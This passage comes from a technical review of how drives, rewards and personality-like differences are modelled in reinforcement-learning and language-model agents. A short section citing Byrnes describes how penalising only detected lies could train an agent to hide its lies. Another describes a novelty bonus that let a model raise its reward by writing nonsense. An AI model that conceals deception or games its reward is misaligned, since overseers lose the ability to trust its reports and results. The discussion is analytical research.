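| High, high | 26 (5.6–22.4) | 60 (61.1–76.9) | 14 (9.4–24.6) |
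| Low, low | 18 (1.4–9.7) | 58 (62.0–86.9) | 24 (8.3–31.7) |
| Low, high | 32 (4.4–12.5) | 48 (74.1–85.9) | 20 (6.9–16.2) |

Simpkins and colleagues count a model as valid if the intervals contain the human percentages. Only four of the 12 intervals do, and the researchers concede that the model "did not achieve formal validation". They still consider the general patterns quite similar, but the pattern in the middle range is wrong. Real students with low achievement motivation and high anxiety chose that range least often, while agents with the same profile chose it most often, in 80% of their tosses.

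The rewards in the paper also cannot explain why the agents chose the middle at all. At a distance of d feet, the achievement reward is d and the anxiety reward is 16 − d, so the combined value is

w₁d + w₂(16 − d) = 16w₂ + (w₁ − w₂)d

This is a straight line. If w₁ is larger, the farthest line is always best, and if w₂ is larger, the nearest is. An agent with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 values the 1-foot line at 9, the 8-foot line at 16 and the 15-foot line at 23. If the weights are equal, all lines have the same value. (The printed code gives the 2-foot line an anxiety reward of 4, presumably a misprint for 14, but this doesn't make the middle any more attractive.)

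Random choices can't account for the result either. The agents picked a random line 20% of the time while learning. If they had also done so in the test, about 7% of their tosses would have come from the middle range, but the reported figures are 69% to 80%. The program that produced the results must have differed from the one in the paper.

One possible missing ingredient is the chance of missing the peg. In Atkinson's own theory, as the Personality Project's *Achievement Motivation and Test Anxiety* sets it out, the appeal of a task is

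appeal = (desire to succeed − fear of failure) × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of success. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 when success is 90% or 10% likely. People with a stronger desire to succeed should therefore choose the middle. If fear is stronger, the bracket is negative and the middle is the worst choice, so these people should prefer very easy or very hard tosses.

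In *A Computational Model of Achievement Motivation for Artificial Agents*, Merrick (2011) tested this formula on the ring toss. All her agents chose the middle range, and she concluded that the formula was unsuitable for artificial agents. But even in the group with low achievement motivation and high anxiety, she set the desire to succeed between 0.8 and 0.9 and the fear of failure between 0.2 and 0.3. The bracket was therefore never negative, so she didn't test the case in which the formula predicts a different choice.

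Merrick's own model replaces P(1 − P) with two S-shaped curves, one for approaching success and one for avoiding failure. Its results did not differ significantly from the students' in any of the 12 cells. However, this close fit is weak evidence for the model, because it has four parameter ranges for each group and only three percentages to match, which must add up to 100.

### Achievement, affiliation and power

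In 2011, Merrick and Kamran Shafi extended the S-shaped curves to the motives of McClelland's theory: achievement, affiliation and power. Their model ranks goals by *incentive* I, from 0 to 1, with harder goals usually having a higher incentive. In the form that Arukgoda, Lakshika and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Agents Inspired by Human Motivation Psychology for Teamwork in Hazardous Environments*, use for an agent with one dominant motive, its tendency to pursue a goal is

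T(I) = S / (1 + e^(−ρ₁(I − M₁))) − S / (1 + e^(−ρ₂(I − M₂)))

The first term rises around I = M₁ and the second cancels it around I = M₂, which leaves a hump between them. S sets the height of the hump, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ set the steepness of its sides. With S = 1, ρ₁ = ρ₂ = 20, M₁ = 0.3 and M₂ = 0.7, the tendency is 0.96 for a goal with an incentive of 0.5 and 0.02 for one at 0.1 or 0.9. This agent is achievement-motivated because it prefers moderate incentives. The hump for the affiliation motive is at low incentives, and the hump for the power motive is at high ones. An agent with mixed motives adds the three humps, and their heights act as its drive weights.

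Merrick and Shafi (2013), in *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation*, reduce a profile to one number, I*, the incentive the agent likes best. The agent then sees each payoff in a game as

perceived payoff = highest payoff − |payoff − I*|

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1 for cooperating with a defector. The table shows how three agents perceive these payoffs. Their I* values come from *The Role of Implicit Motives in Strategic Decision-Making* (Merrick, 2015).

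| Motive | Defects alone | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperates alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (I* = 3.9) | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | Always defect |
| Achievement (I* = 2.6) | 2.6 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 | Do what the other player does |
| Affiliation (I* = 1.1) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | Always cooperate |

Merrick and Shafi cite some supporting human data from a 1968 study by Kenneth Terhune, which paired people who had the same dominant motive. When both players cooperated in the first round, they both cooperated in 46.8% of later rounds if they were achievement-motivated and in 9.4% if they were power-motivated.

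Merrick also tested the motives in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck and each would rather let the other dig. Power-motivated agents leave the digging to the other driver, which fits their behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. Achievement-motivated agents dig regardless of what the other driver does. Affiliation-motivated agents, which always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, copy the other driver, even if that means nobody digs.

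The game of chicken exposes a problem with the affiliation motive. Two drivers race towards each other, and the payoff is lowest if neither swerves. An agent with a very low I* likes this outcome best, because the formula makes small payoffs attractive. It cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, without considering the other player's payoff. An observer who took that cooperation for friendliness would be surprised when the agent didn't swerve in chicken.

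In *Profiles of Achievement, Affiliation and Power Motivation*, Merrick (2016) tested the three profiles more directly across tasks by tuning them for roulette and then using them in agents that played the prisoner's dilemma. The agents competed and cooperated in different ways, with some similarities to human players.

### Motives in a team of firefighters

Arukgoda and colleagues put these motives into teams of 12 agents that fight a spreading fire on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The agents can put out burning cells or protect houses and trees before the fire arrives. The researchers gave each kind of goal a significance, from 1 for protecting a slow-burning tree to 13 for putting out a burning house. The incentive also depends on company:

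I = c₁ + c₂ × e^(−(1 − significance/13)) × e^(α(1 − a/a_max))

Here a is the number of agents near the goal, a_max is the most that could be there, and c₁, c₂ and α are constants. A burning patch of bare ground has a significance of 4. With the same number of agents nearby, the part after c₁ is twice as large for a burning house. Power-motivated agents prefer important goals with no other agents nearby, while affiliation-motivated agents prefer minor goals with others nearby. Two other rules can override the motive. One sends an agent to a fire in the next cell, and the other sends it to help a colleague.

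The researchers compared 28 mixtures of the three motives and simulated each 20,000 times at each level of risk. When the fire spread slowly, teams of only affiliation-motivated agents saved the most property. When it spread faster and each house or tree needed two agents, the best teams included more power-motivated agents and even more achievement-motivated ones. When one agent was enough for each job, mixtures of power and achievement did best at high risk.

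Some of these differences are tiny. At the lowest risk with two agents per job, every team averaged between about 99.96 and 100 steps, and the limit was 100. The results also depend on the significance values, which the researchers chose for demonstration. The agents follow written rules and do not learn.

Power-motivated agents had to act against their motive more often than the researchers expected. The formula favored isolated goals, but a fast-spreading fire creates new goals close together, where other agents are already working. An agent with a fixed profile may therefore show its personality less in some situations than in others, as people do.

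### Populations with different social preferences

The agents in McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, learn their behaviour, and each has its own preference for how to divide rewards. The preference is an angle, the agent's *Social Value Orientation*. The actual division also has an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

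An angle of 0° means that the agent gets everything, 45° that it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° that it gets nothing. The agent's total reward is

total reward = own reward − w × |preferred angle − θ|

With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, an agent that prefers 75° loses 0.10 when the split is equal.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on two games, drawing five agents at random for each episode. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples, and a patch dies once someone takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. When all agents preferred 0°, they failed to cooperate in either game. When all preferred 90°, the group collected many apples, but a few agents received most of the reward while the rest served them.

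Populations with varied preferences had a higher median return than uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. This advantage may come from their average preference rather than from variety, because the best varied populations averaged 75°, while the uniform ones had preferences of 0°, 45° or 90°. The two kinds can be compared directly only at 45°, where the varied populations collected somewhat more in HarvestPatch (764 against 666, with large differences between populations) and both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup.

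The evidence about individuals is stronger. The researchers recorded 100 episodes with one successful varied population from each game. Agents with higher preferred angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept farther from others, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and left for the river while apples were still in view. All agents used the same learning algorithm and played with changing partners, so the preference is a plausible cause of these differences.

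People notice such differences too. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) trained agents on Coins, a game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player points. Some agents preferred 0° and others 45°. Half of each kind had a "trembling hand", which made them clumsy by replacing half of their actions. In the first study, 101 people played three rounds with each of four agents and rated the agent after every round. Participants rated the 45° agents as much warmer, and the agents without a trembling hand as more competent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of their ratings across the three rounds was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent".

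### How the studies score

| Study | Stable over time | Consistent across tasks | Recognisable traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simpkins and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No, since opposite profiles chose similar distances |
| Merrick and Shafi | Not tested, since I* is constant | Yes for power, doubtful for affiliation | Partly |
| Arukgoda and colleagues | Not tested | Two versions of one task | Only in the results of whole teams |
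| McKee and colleagues, apple games | Over 100 episodes, with no learning in between | Similar effects in two games, but with different agents | Measurable, but no observers |
| McKee and colleagues, Coins | Over three rounds | Not tested | Yes |

The case for calling a profile a personality is strongest for social preferences, where the same kind of setting affected behaviour in three games and people could perceive the result. No study followed the same learning agents from one task to another or retested them after more training. Yoshida and colleagues did neither when they varied the drive weights of their simulated animals.

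A suitable experiment would train ten agents on each of several profiles, test each agent repeatedly in two unrelated tasks, then train them all further and test them again. Suppose that in one task the variance is 4 between profiles, 3 between agents with the same profile, and 3 between repeated tests of the same agent. The agents' repeatability is then 7/10, but the profiles account for only 4/10 of the variance. The other 3/10 comes from lasting differences between agents that the designer gave the same weights.

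## Where drives and differences come from when nobody sets them

A designer set the drive weights for the agents in the previous section, but animals' drives evolved. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a simple artificial counterpart to evolution, in which a program tries thousands of reward functions and keeps the one whose learners do best.

### The optimal reward problem

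The program needs a *fitness function*, which scores an agent's whole life, for example by counting its meals. It tests each reward function r in four steps:

1. Pick an environment at random from those in which the agent should do well.
2. Start an inexperienced learner there and let it learn from r for a fixed lifetime.
3. Score that life with the fitness function.
4. Repeat in other environments and average the scores.

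The *optimal reward* is the one with the highest average:

r* = the r that maximises E[fitness of an agent that learns from r]

The agent learns only from r. The obvious candidate for r is fitness itself, with a reward of 1 for each meal and 0 otherwise. Because the optimal reward is the best of all the candidates, it can never do worse than this one, and it may do better. Yang's agents chose their own need weights, so they could raise their reward by valuing whatever was easiest to get. That would not help here, because the fitness function stays the same whatever the agent values.

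### Rewards for water, play and variety

In the first experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Each step without hunger adds 1 to the agent's fitness, and hunger returns one step after a meal. Drinking doesn't add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The locations of food and water change from one life to the next, so each agent has to find them itself.

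The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 to one that was only hungry, and a positive reward after a meal. A hungry agent's reward therefore rose by 0.04 per step as soon as it drank, well before the meal that drinking made possible. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst, and fitness peaked when that penalty was 0.04. Some other reward functions made it so rewarding not to be thirsty that the agent ate too little.

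The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. When a box held food, the agent had to eat it in the step after opening the box or the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 otherwise, so opening even an empty box reduced the penalty. The agent spent the first half of the run opening empty boxes, and when the food arrived it ate at nearly its full rate from the start. Agents with a reward based only on hunger still had to learn to open the boxes.

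Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, added a third experiment, in which the reward for eating fails almost completely. A bird lives among three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when it is in the same cell. It learns a model of its world and plans ahead with it, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Its reward is

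reward = w₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last made the same move from the same cell. The table shows the average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

| Reward | w₁ (eating) | w₂ (variety) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

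The second row results from how the bird builds its model. After its first meal, the model contains one cell where a worm has appeared, so the bird keeps stepping out of that cell and back in. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of a worm there, but never to zero, and the model predicts no food anywhere else. The bird can repeat this for the rest of its life because the next worm is always in another corridor.

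The reward for variety breaks the loop. Stepping in and out repeats each move every two steps, so 1 − 1/c is only 0.5. A tour that repeats each move every ten steps raises it to 0.9 and takes the bird past the worms. This reward recovers with time, which suits a world where the food keeps moving, whereas a bonus based on visit counts would fade as the bird got to know the corridors.

The search set the weights of these drives, but the researchers chose the variables a reward could depend on. The search could reward drinking, opening boxes or varied moves only because those variables included thirst, the state of the boxes and the time since the last move.

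### Making up for an agent's limits

A learner rewarded only for meals could eventually find the best way to get them if it had unlimited time and a full view of its world. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that other rewards help because real agents have limits, and that designers should often give an agent goals that differ from their own.

One test of this used a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Getting to the worm and eating it could take up to eight steps. With no planning at all, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. With eight or more steps of planning, the reward for eating alone was already optimal. Between those extremes, adding the reward for variety helped, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have. When the bird couldn't see distant worms, the best reward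 let it eat at about 65% of the rate of a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked.

The right reward depends on the agent's limits. In another world, a dark room lies between two corners where worms appear, and the bird can't tell the room's two cells apart. When rewarded only for eating, it keeps entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. The best reward includes a large penalty for being where the model makes systematic errors, so the bird takes the long way round. This raised its catch from 1.4 to 9.0 worms per 100 steps. A curious agent would be rewarded for the same kind of error, so whether prediction error should attract or repel an agent depends on whether the agent can learn from it.

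The bird that revisited one empty cell was already following the best policy according to its model, so it needed a reward that made a different policy best. The potential-based bonuses in the section on combining drives would not have helped, because they leave the best policy unchanged.

### Rewards that evolve or learn

Singh and colleagues searched through lists of reward functions without simulating reproduction. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) had earlier used simulated evolution to set the starting weights of two neural networks in each agent, one for choosing actions and one for evaluating situations. Singh and colleagues point out that this evolves secondary rewards, the learned forecasts of what is good, rather than the primary rewards from which an agent learns those forecasts.

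In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), no program scores the agents. Agents that maintain their energy live longer and have more children, and each child inherits its parent's reward function with random changes. The rewards started at random values, and a positive reward for food evolved, as one would expect. The same kind of selection produced opposite rewards for movement, some slightly negative and others strongly positive. A small penalty for moving saves energy, but a large reward can make agents too active to forage efficiently.

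Testing thousands of reward functions one by one is impractical if the reward function is itself a neural network. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward in small steps while the agent was learning. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, developed this idea for a reward network that takes the agent's whole history as input. Their method has two loops:

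- In the inner loop, an agent with a random starting policy learns only from the rewards that the network produces.
- In the outer loop, the program works out how a small change to the network would have changed the agent's policy, and how the new policy would have changed the *task* reward over the agent's lifetime. It then changes the network in the direction that raises the task reward.

If a slightly higher reward for unvisited rooms would have led the agent to explore more rooms and reach the goal sooner, the outer loop raises that reward. Tracing such effects through thousands of policy updates would take too much computation, so the program traces them through only a few updates and uses a second network to estimate the return over the rest of the agent's lifetime.

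One test used a set of rooms with an invisible goal, which stayed in place for the 200 episodes of an agent's lifetime and moved before the next lifetime. A good reward function has to favour unvisited places until the agent finds the goal, and then favour returning to the goal. Zheng and colleagues report that their network learned to reward exploring uncertain states, although nobody had written a novelty bonus into it.

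The learned rewards also worked for new kinds of agents and in environments with changed rules, where copied policies did poorly. For example, if someone swaps an agent's left and right controls, an agent with a copied policy walks the wrong way, but an agent rewarded for reaching certain places can relearn how to get there. The drawback is that a reward changes behaviour only as the agent learns from it, whereas a copied policy works immediately.

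In all the methods that search for or learn a reward, someone still chooses the fitness function or the task. Gershman notes that this outside standard stops the program from giving everything the highest score.

### Which reward produces which motive?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that nobody knows which reward function would make a powerful AI care about people. He estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, which mostly studies how the brain learns from its innate rewards rather than what those rewards are. The reward function is a small piece of code, but it has an enormous influence on what a program learns. For example, reversing the signs of the rewards makes an Othello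 program learn to lose instead of win.

A reward function can fit several motives. Byrnes points out that a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous, because a program can punish only the lies it detects. An agent trained with this penalty might become honest or become good at hiding its lies.

The work on optimal rewards supplies part of what Byrnes asks for. It defines what makes one reward function better than another and confirms that the best one is hard to guess. The best reward for catching worms changed with the bird's memory, its planning and the layout of its world.

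But the fitness function scores behaviour, and behaviour doesn't always reveal the motive behind it. The bird that caught 409 worms earned about 60 points from eating them. It would have earned several thousand from variety even if it had repeated every move after two steps. At most about 1% of its reward therefore came from food, although someone watching it forage would probably have said it was after worms. If the worms disappeared, it could keep touring the corridors for nearly the same total.

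A search for optimal rewards would also face the problem with lying that Byrnes describes. If the fitness function counts only detected lies, an honest agent and a skilful liar get the same score. The search also has to run agents through many complete lifetimes, including very bad ones, which is acceptable in a grid world but not with a powerful system acting in the real world.

### Paying agents to be recognisable

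A search for the optimal reward ends with one reward function for all agents, so it does not explain why individuals differ. One way to make them differ is to reward it. Jiang and Lu (2021), in *The Emergence of Individuality*, do this for teams, because teammates who learn together tend to learn the same behaviour. The reward of agent i is

reward = r + α × p(i | oᵢ)

Here r is the reward that the whole team shares, oᵢ is what agent i observes, and α is a weight. A separate network, the *classifier*, predicts which agent made an observation, and p(i | oᵢ) is the probability it assigns to the correct agent. The reward for distinct skills uses the same kind of classifier to predict a skill label instead of an agent's number.

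Suppose a designer rewards four agents for behaving differently from one another but doesn't choose what each will do. With no information to tell the agents apart, a classifier gives each a probability of 0.25. If agent 3 happens to visit the north room more often than the others, the classifier's probability for agent 3 in that room might rise to 0.4. This increases agent 3's reward for being there, so it has a reason to go more often, which makes the classifier more certain and raises the reward again.

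This cycle has trouble starting because agents that behave alike all get about 0.25 everywhere. Jiang and Lu therefore also train the classifier to give confident answers, and to give similar answers for observations that one agent makes close together in time. Both additions help it pick up small differences early.

In one test, four agents started in the middle of a maze with dots to eat in the surrounding rooms, and the team's reward was the total number of dots eaten. With a standard method, three agents crowded into the same room. With the new reward and both additions to the classifier's training, each agent went to a different room, and the team ate the most dots. The new reward alone brought only a small improvement.

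This is a useful way to divide work, but the maze gives little evidence of personality in the previous section's sense. The agents are rewarded for any recognisable difference between them, and here they differed in which room they went to. An agent that prefers the north room of one maze may have no corresponding habit in another.

### Differences that nobody rewards

Govoni and colleagues think it is implausible that animals receive a direct reward for diversity, and they propose looking for differences that arise without one. Their paper sets out a research programme and reports no new experiment.

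Two training runs of the same program usually differ somewhat because the starting weights and exploratory moves are random. Govoni and colleagues doubt that randomness alone can reliably produce differences as wide as those among animals. They suggest that processes that can amplify or sustain a chance difference may also contribute.

One of these is *path dependence*, in which early events steer later ones. Suppose each of two charging stations is free half the time. Every robot tries both once, then always goes to the one with the better record. Half the robots will find exactly one station free on their first tries. A robot that found only the east station free starts with averages of 1 for east and 0 for west. The average for east later falls to about 0.5 but never reaches 0, so the robot never tries west again. A robot with the opposite luck always goes west. The two robots have the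 same reward and learning rule but keep different habits for life. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after the person who burns a hand once and then avoids all stoves. If the robots picked a station at random one time in ten, they would learn that the stations are equally good, and the difference would fade.

Such accidents can have a larger effect when there are trade-offs like those in the previous section. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, evolutionary algorithms found a range of strategies that performed equally well, and the agents' visual acuity affected how much the strategies varied. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents that learn individually would vary in the same way.

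Social life can also preserve differences between individuals. An animal that behaves consistently is easier for others to predict, which can benefit it when the animals have to respond to one another. Common methods for training groups of agents work against such differences, because the agents often share one network's weights.

### Five identical agents

Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, simulated the kind of feedback that can make an accident last. Five agents move between four states: calm, alert, impulsive and pessimistic. Each state has a fixed style of behaviour, and all agents start with the same probabilities of moving from one state to another. After each step, an agent's preference for its present state changes by

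0.05 × tanh(2 × (fit − 0.8 + noise))

The fit measures how well the state's behaviour matches what Liu calls the agent's "experience need", three numbers that drift at random and separately for each agent. Without noise, a fit of 0.95 raises the preference by about 0.015 and a fit of 0.65 lowers it by the same amount. The agent enters preferred states more often, so its preference for a state that fits well has more chances to increase.

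Over 30 runs of 600 steps, the five agents ended up with 2.8 different dominant states on average. The distance between their transition probabilities rose from 0.03 to 1.91. In a control group, the program computed the same feedback but never applied it, and the distance stayed at zero.

The result of that comparison was almost inevitable, since agents whose probabilities never change cannot drift apart. The agents also started out identical, but each then had its own random history. The simulation therefore shows feedback turning different histories into different habits, rather than differences arising from nothing. Liu describes the architecture as social, but in this simulation an agent's preferences don't depend on what the other agents do, so each could have diverged just as well alone.

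In a further test, Liu reversed the feedback for each agent's dominant state after 300 steps. All 150 agents switched to another state, half of them within about 152 steps. This suggests that the agents' habits last only as long as experience supports them.

A stronger experiment on why agents with the same drive weights come to differ would control their histories. A researcher could record one agent's early experience and train twenty new agents on the recording before letting them act for themselves. If all twenty developed that agent's habits, early experience would be the likely cause. If they differed as much as before, the cause would more likely be their random starting weights or later luck. Training every agent for longer would show whether the differences came only from unfinished learning. If the agents also had a reward for being recognisable, training another group without it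 would show how much that reward had contributed to the differences.

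## Drives in language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far learned only from their rewards. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any reward, and that text describes many curious, hungry and lazy characters. A designer can therefore give it a drive either by adding a reward during further training or by describing the drive in words and leaving the model to act on the description. Researchers have also left models without a task to see what they do. Papers use words such as "curiosity" and "motivation" in all three cases, but only training with the added reward changes the model's weights.

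### A bonus for unexpected answers

Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, the program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar solutions more likely. The model tends to settle early on a few ways of solving problems and stop trying others, which an exploration bonus is meant to prevent.

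Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for "curiosity-driven exploration"), reward a model for writing answers that it considers improbable. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The bonus is the average surprisal of the tokens in an answer:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(token | question and earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens and π is the model's probability. The total reward is

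reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

where r is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ caps it, and ω is a weight that usually shrinks during training. Suppose r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with ω = α = 1 and κ = 4:

| | Confident answer (B = 0.1) | Unusual answer (B = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.75 |

Unusual correct answers get the highest reward, and confident mistakes get the lowest. The cap prevents a wrong answer from getting a higher reward than a correct one, no matter how unusual the wrong answer is.

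A second version of the bonus resembles the disagreement reward for curious agents. Several estimators are trained on different samples of the model's experience, and the bonus is larger when their predictions of an answer's score differ more. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about 3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, over the same training without a bonus. They had first tried a count-based bonus that grouped answers by similarity, but most answers fell into the same few groups.

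Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use random network distillation instead. The predictor and target networks receive the language model's internal activity as it processes an answer, rather than an image from a game. The reward is

reward = c + λ × novelty × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − penalty for very long answers

where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. When they paid the bonus for wrong answers too, training became unstable, because a model could raise its reward by writing new kinds of nonsense. *ExTra* (2026), which measures novelty by comparing the meanings of answers, also pays only for correct ones.

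Even with this restriction, adding the bonus to DAPO, a standard training method, made the answers more varied but left the model slightly worse at mathematics and with less general knowledge. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a reward for mathematics does not measure general knowledge, so a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still score well.

The proposed method, ExpDis, uses two copies of the model. The *explorer* trains with the bonus for 200 steps. A program then selects up to 500 of its correct solutions, keeping only the shortest for each problem. The *student* learns to imitate these, then trains for another 100 steps without the bonus. Across three small models, ExpDis beat DAPO on mathematics with the same number of reinforcement learning steps. A single round also beat DAPO trained for four times as many steps, and several shorter rounds did even better.

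A novelty bonus helps less if the model already explores widely. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent that answers questions by looking up documents received a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. It learned to solve four new problems but lost the ability to solve three others, and an agent trained without the bonus gained more. Before this training, the model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem.

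The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that some easily computed measures of novelty fail to distinguish unusual wording from useful exploration. It also lists INTUITOR, a method that rewards a model only for being certain of its answers. This reward is nearly the opposite of the bonus in CDE, but the survey classes both as intrinsic motivation.

### Are these bonuses curiosity?

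Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that they are not. One of the co-authors is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed the early rewards for prediction error and learning progress. The paper, from November 2026, would call a language-model agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve as it acts, because of what it observes.
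- It chooses actions partly for what they will teach it.
- It keeps what it has learned after the text of the session is gone.

Open-ended curiosity also requires the agent to choose what to investigate. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would work out what each of its hypotheses predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and revise them before choosing the next experiment. An agent that wrote many varied hypotheses and tested them in any order would only be sampling.

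Amayuelas and colleagues say CDE fails the first condition because its bonus measures how improbable the model's own answer was. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module instead rewards errors in predicting what happens after an action. The objection to CDE also applies to ExpDis, whose predictors use only the model's activity. It applies less well to CDE's disagreement bonus, because the estimators predict a score that comes from outside the model.

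The second condition is stricter. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so training with a bonus cannot make the finished model curious in this sense. The same would be true of a Doom agent whose forward model stopped learning after training.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a model's predictions also improve as its *context*, the text it is working from, fills with observations. But they argue that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that the improvement disappears with the context. They cite WorldLLM as a system that meets all four conditions without changing any weights. It writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language, revises them after each round of observations, and chooses actions according to how well the hypotheses predict the results. Rewarding prediction error worked best in WorldLLM, while rewarding learning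 progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate.

Their conditions are a sensible guide to what "curiosity" should mean, but a bonus for varied answers can improve a model's results in mathematics even if it doesn't make the model curious.

### Need levels in the prompt

The second approach requires no training. A program tracks an agent's needs and writes their levels into the *prompt*, the text the language model receives. The model then outputs the agent's next action.

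Yan, Piao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Generative Social Agents via Theory-Informed Workflow Design*, built simulated city residents in this way, with needs from Maslow's hierarchy. Hunger and fatigue follow a formula based on Hull's drive-reduction theory:

need = min(maximum, previous need + natural increase − amount the last action satisfied)

If hunger is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and rises by 0.1 per step, a dinner that reduces it by 0.5 leaves it at 0.2 at the end of the step. For safety and company, the language model itself estimates how much each event changes the need. A snub from a friend might raise the need for company.

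The model then lists actions that could meet the current need and scores each one on how much the agent likes it, how much other people would approve and how easy it is. In a sample prompt, cooking at home scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, while ordering food scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the averages are 0.80 and 0.67, so the agent cooks.

The model in this system acts on a hunger value of 0.6 because it has learned from text what hungry people do. The system does not reward eating, so hunger is not a drive in the sense used in the earlier sections.

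Yan and colleagues compared the agents' movements with those recorded for 159 people in Beijing over a week. The table shows the errors on four measures. Act2Loc is an earlier method that combines machine learning with a mechanistic model of movement.

| Method | Spread of movement | Places visited per day | Number of intentions per day | Order of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with needs | 0.023 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.094 |
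| Agents without needs | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.171 | 0.392 |
| Act2Loc | 0.024 | 0.042 | 0.131 | 0.391 |

Need levels made the agents far more realistic. The agents were barely better than Act2Loc at reproducing where people went, but clearly better at reproducing the order of people's intended activities. The comparison doesn't test Maslow's ordering, because the version without needs lacked the whole motivation module. The printed formulas also update each need separately and have no rule that puts hunger before friendship. An unordered list of needs or a typical daily timetable might have worked just as well.

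### Seven values in a household

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, give a simulated household agent values instead of needs. They adapted seven from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values: bodily security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment (getting more out of everyday activities). A *persona* is a list of seven fixed weights, and the agent's plan should maximise

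total value gain = Σ over steps (w₁ × gain in value 1 + … + w₇ × gain in value 7)

This is the weighted sum from the section on combining drives, with the drive weights as the persona.

The agent, called ValuePlanner, doesn't learn from this sum. A language model proposes a list of goals based on the persona, then criticises and revises the list in response to a second prompt. A conventional planning program then works out the individual actions and rejects impossible goals.

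Zhang and colleagues tested five personas, each starting either rested and fed or exhausted and hungry. ValuePlanner had an average value gain of 17.1, compared with 11.9 for the best of four rival methods, and used 16 different kinds of action, compared with at most 11 for the rivals. But it did not express its persona more clearly. An evaluator tried to infer each agent's priorities from its actions, and the match with the true weights was 0.80 for ValuePlanner and 0.75 to 0.81 for the rivals (1 would be a perfect match). ReAct, a simple method that plans one step at a time, had the highest match but the lowest value gain.

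The evaluator, which also scored the value gains, was a language model. ValuePlanner's critic checks for the same qualities as the evaluator, so the method may partly be optimizing for what a language model scores highly. Two small studies with people provide some reassurance. In one, 13 participants compared pairs of runs, and their preferences correlated strongly with the evaluator's scores. In the other, people who saw only the actions inferred the agents' priorities better than chance.

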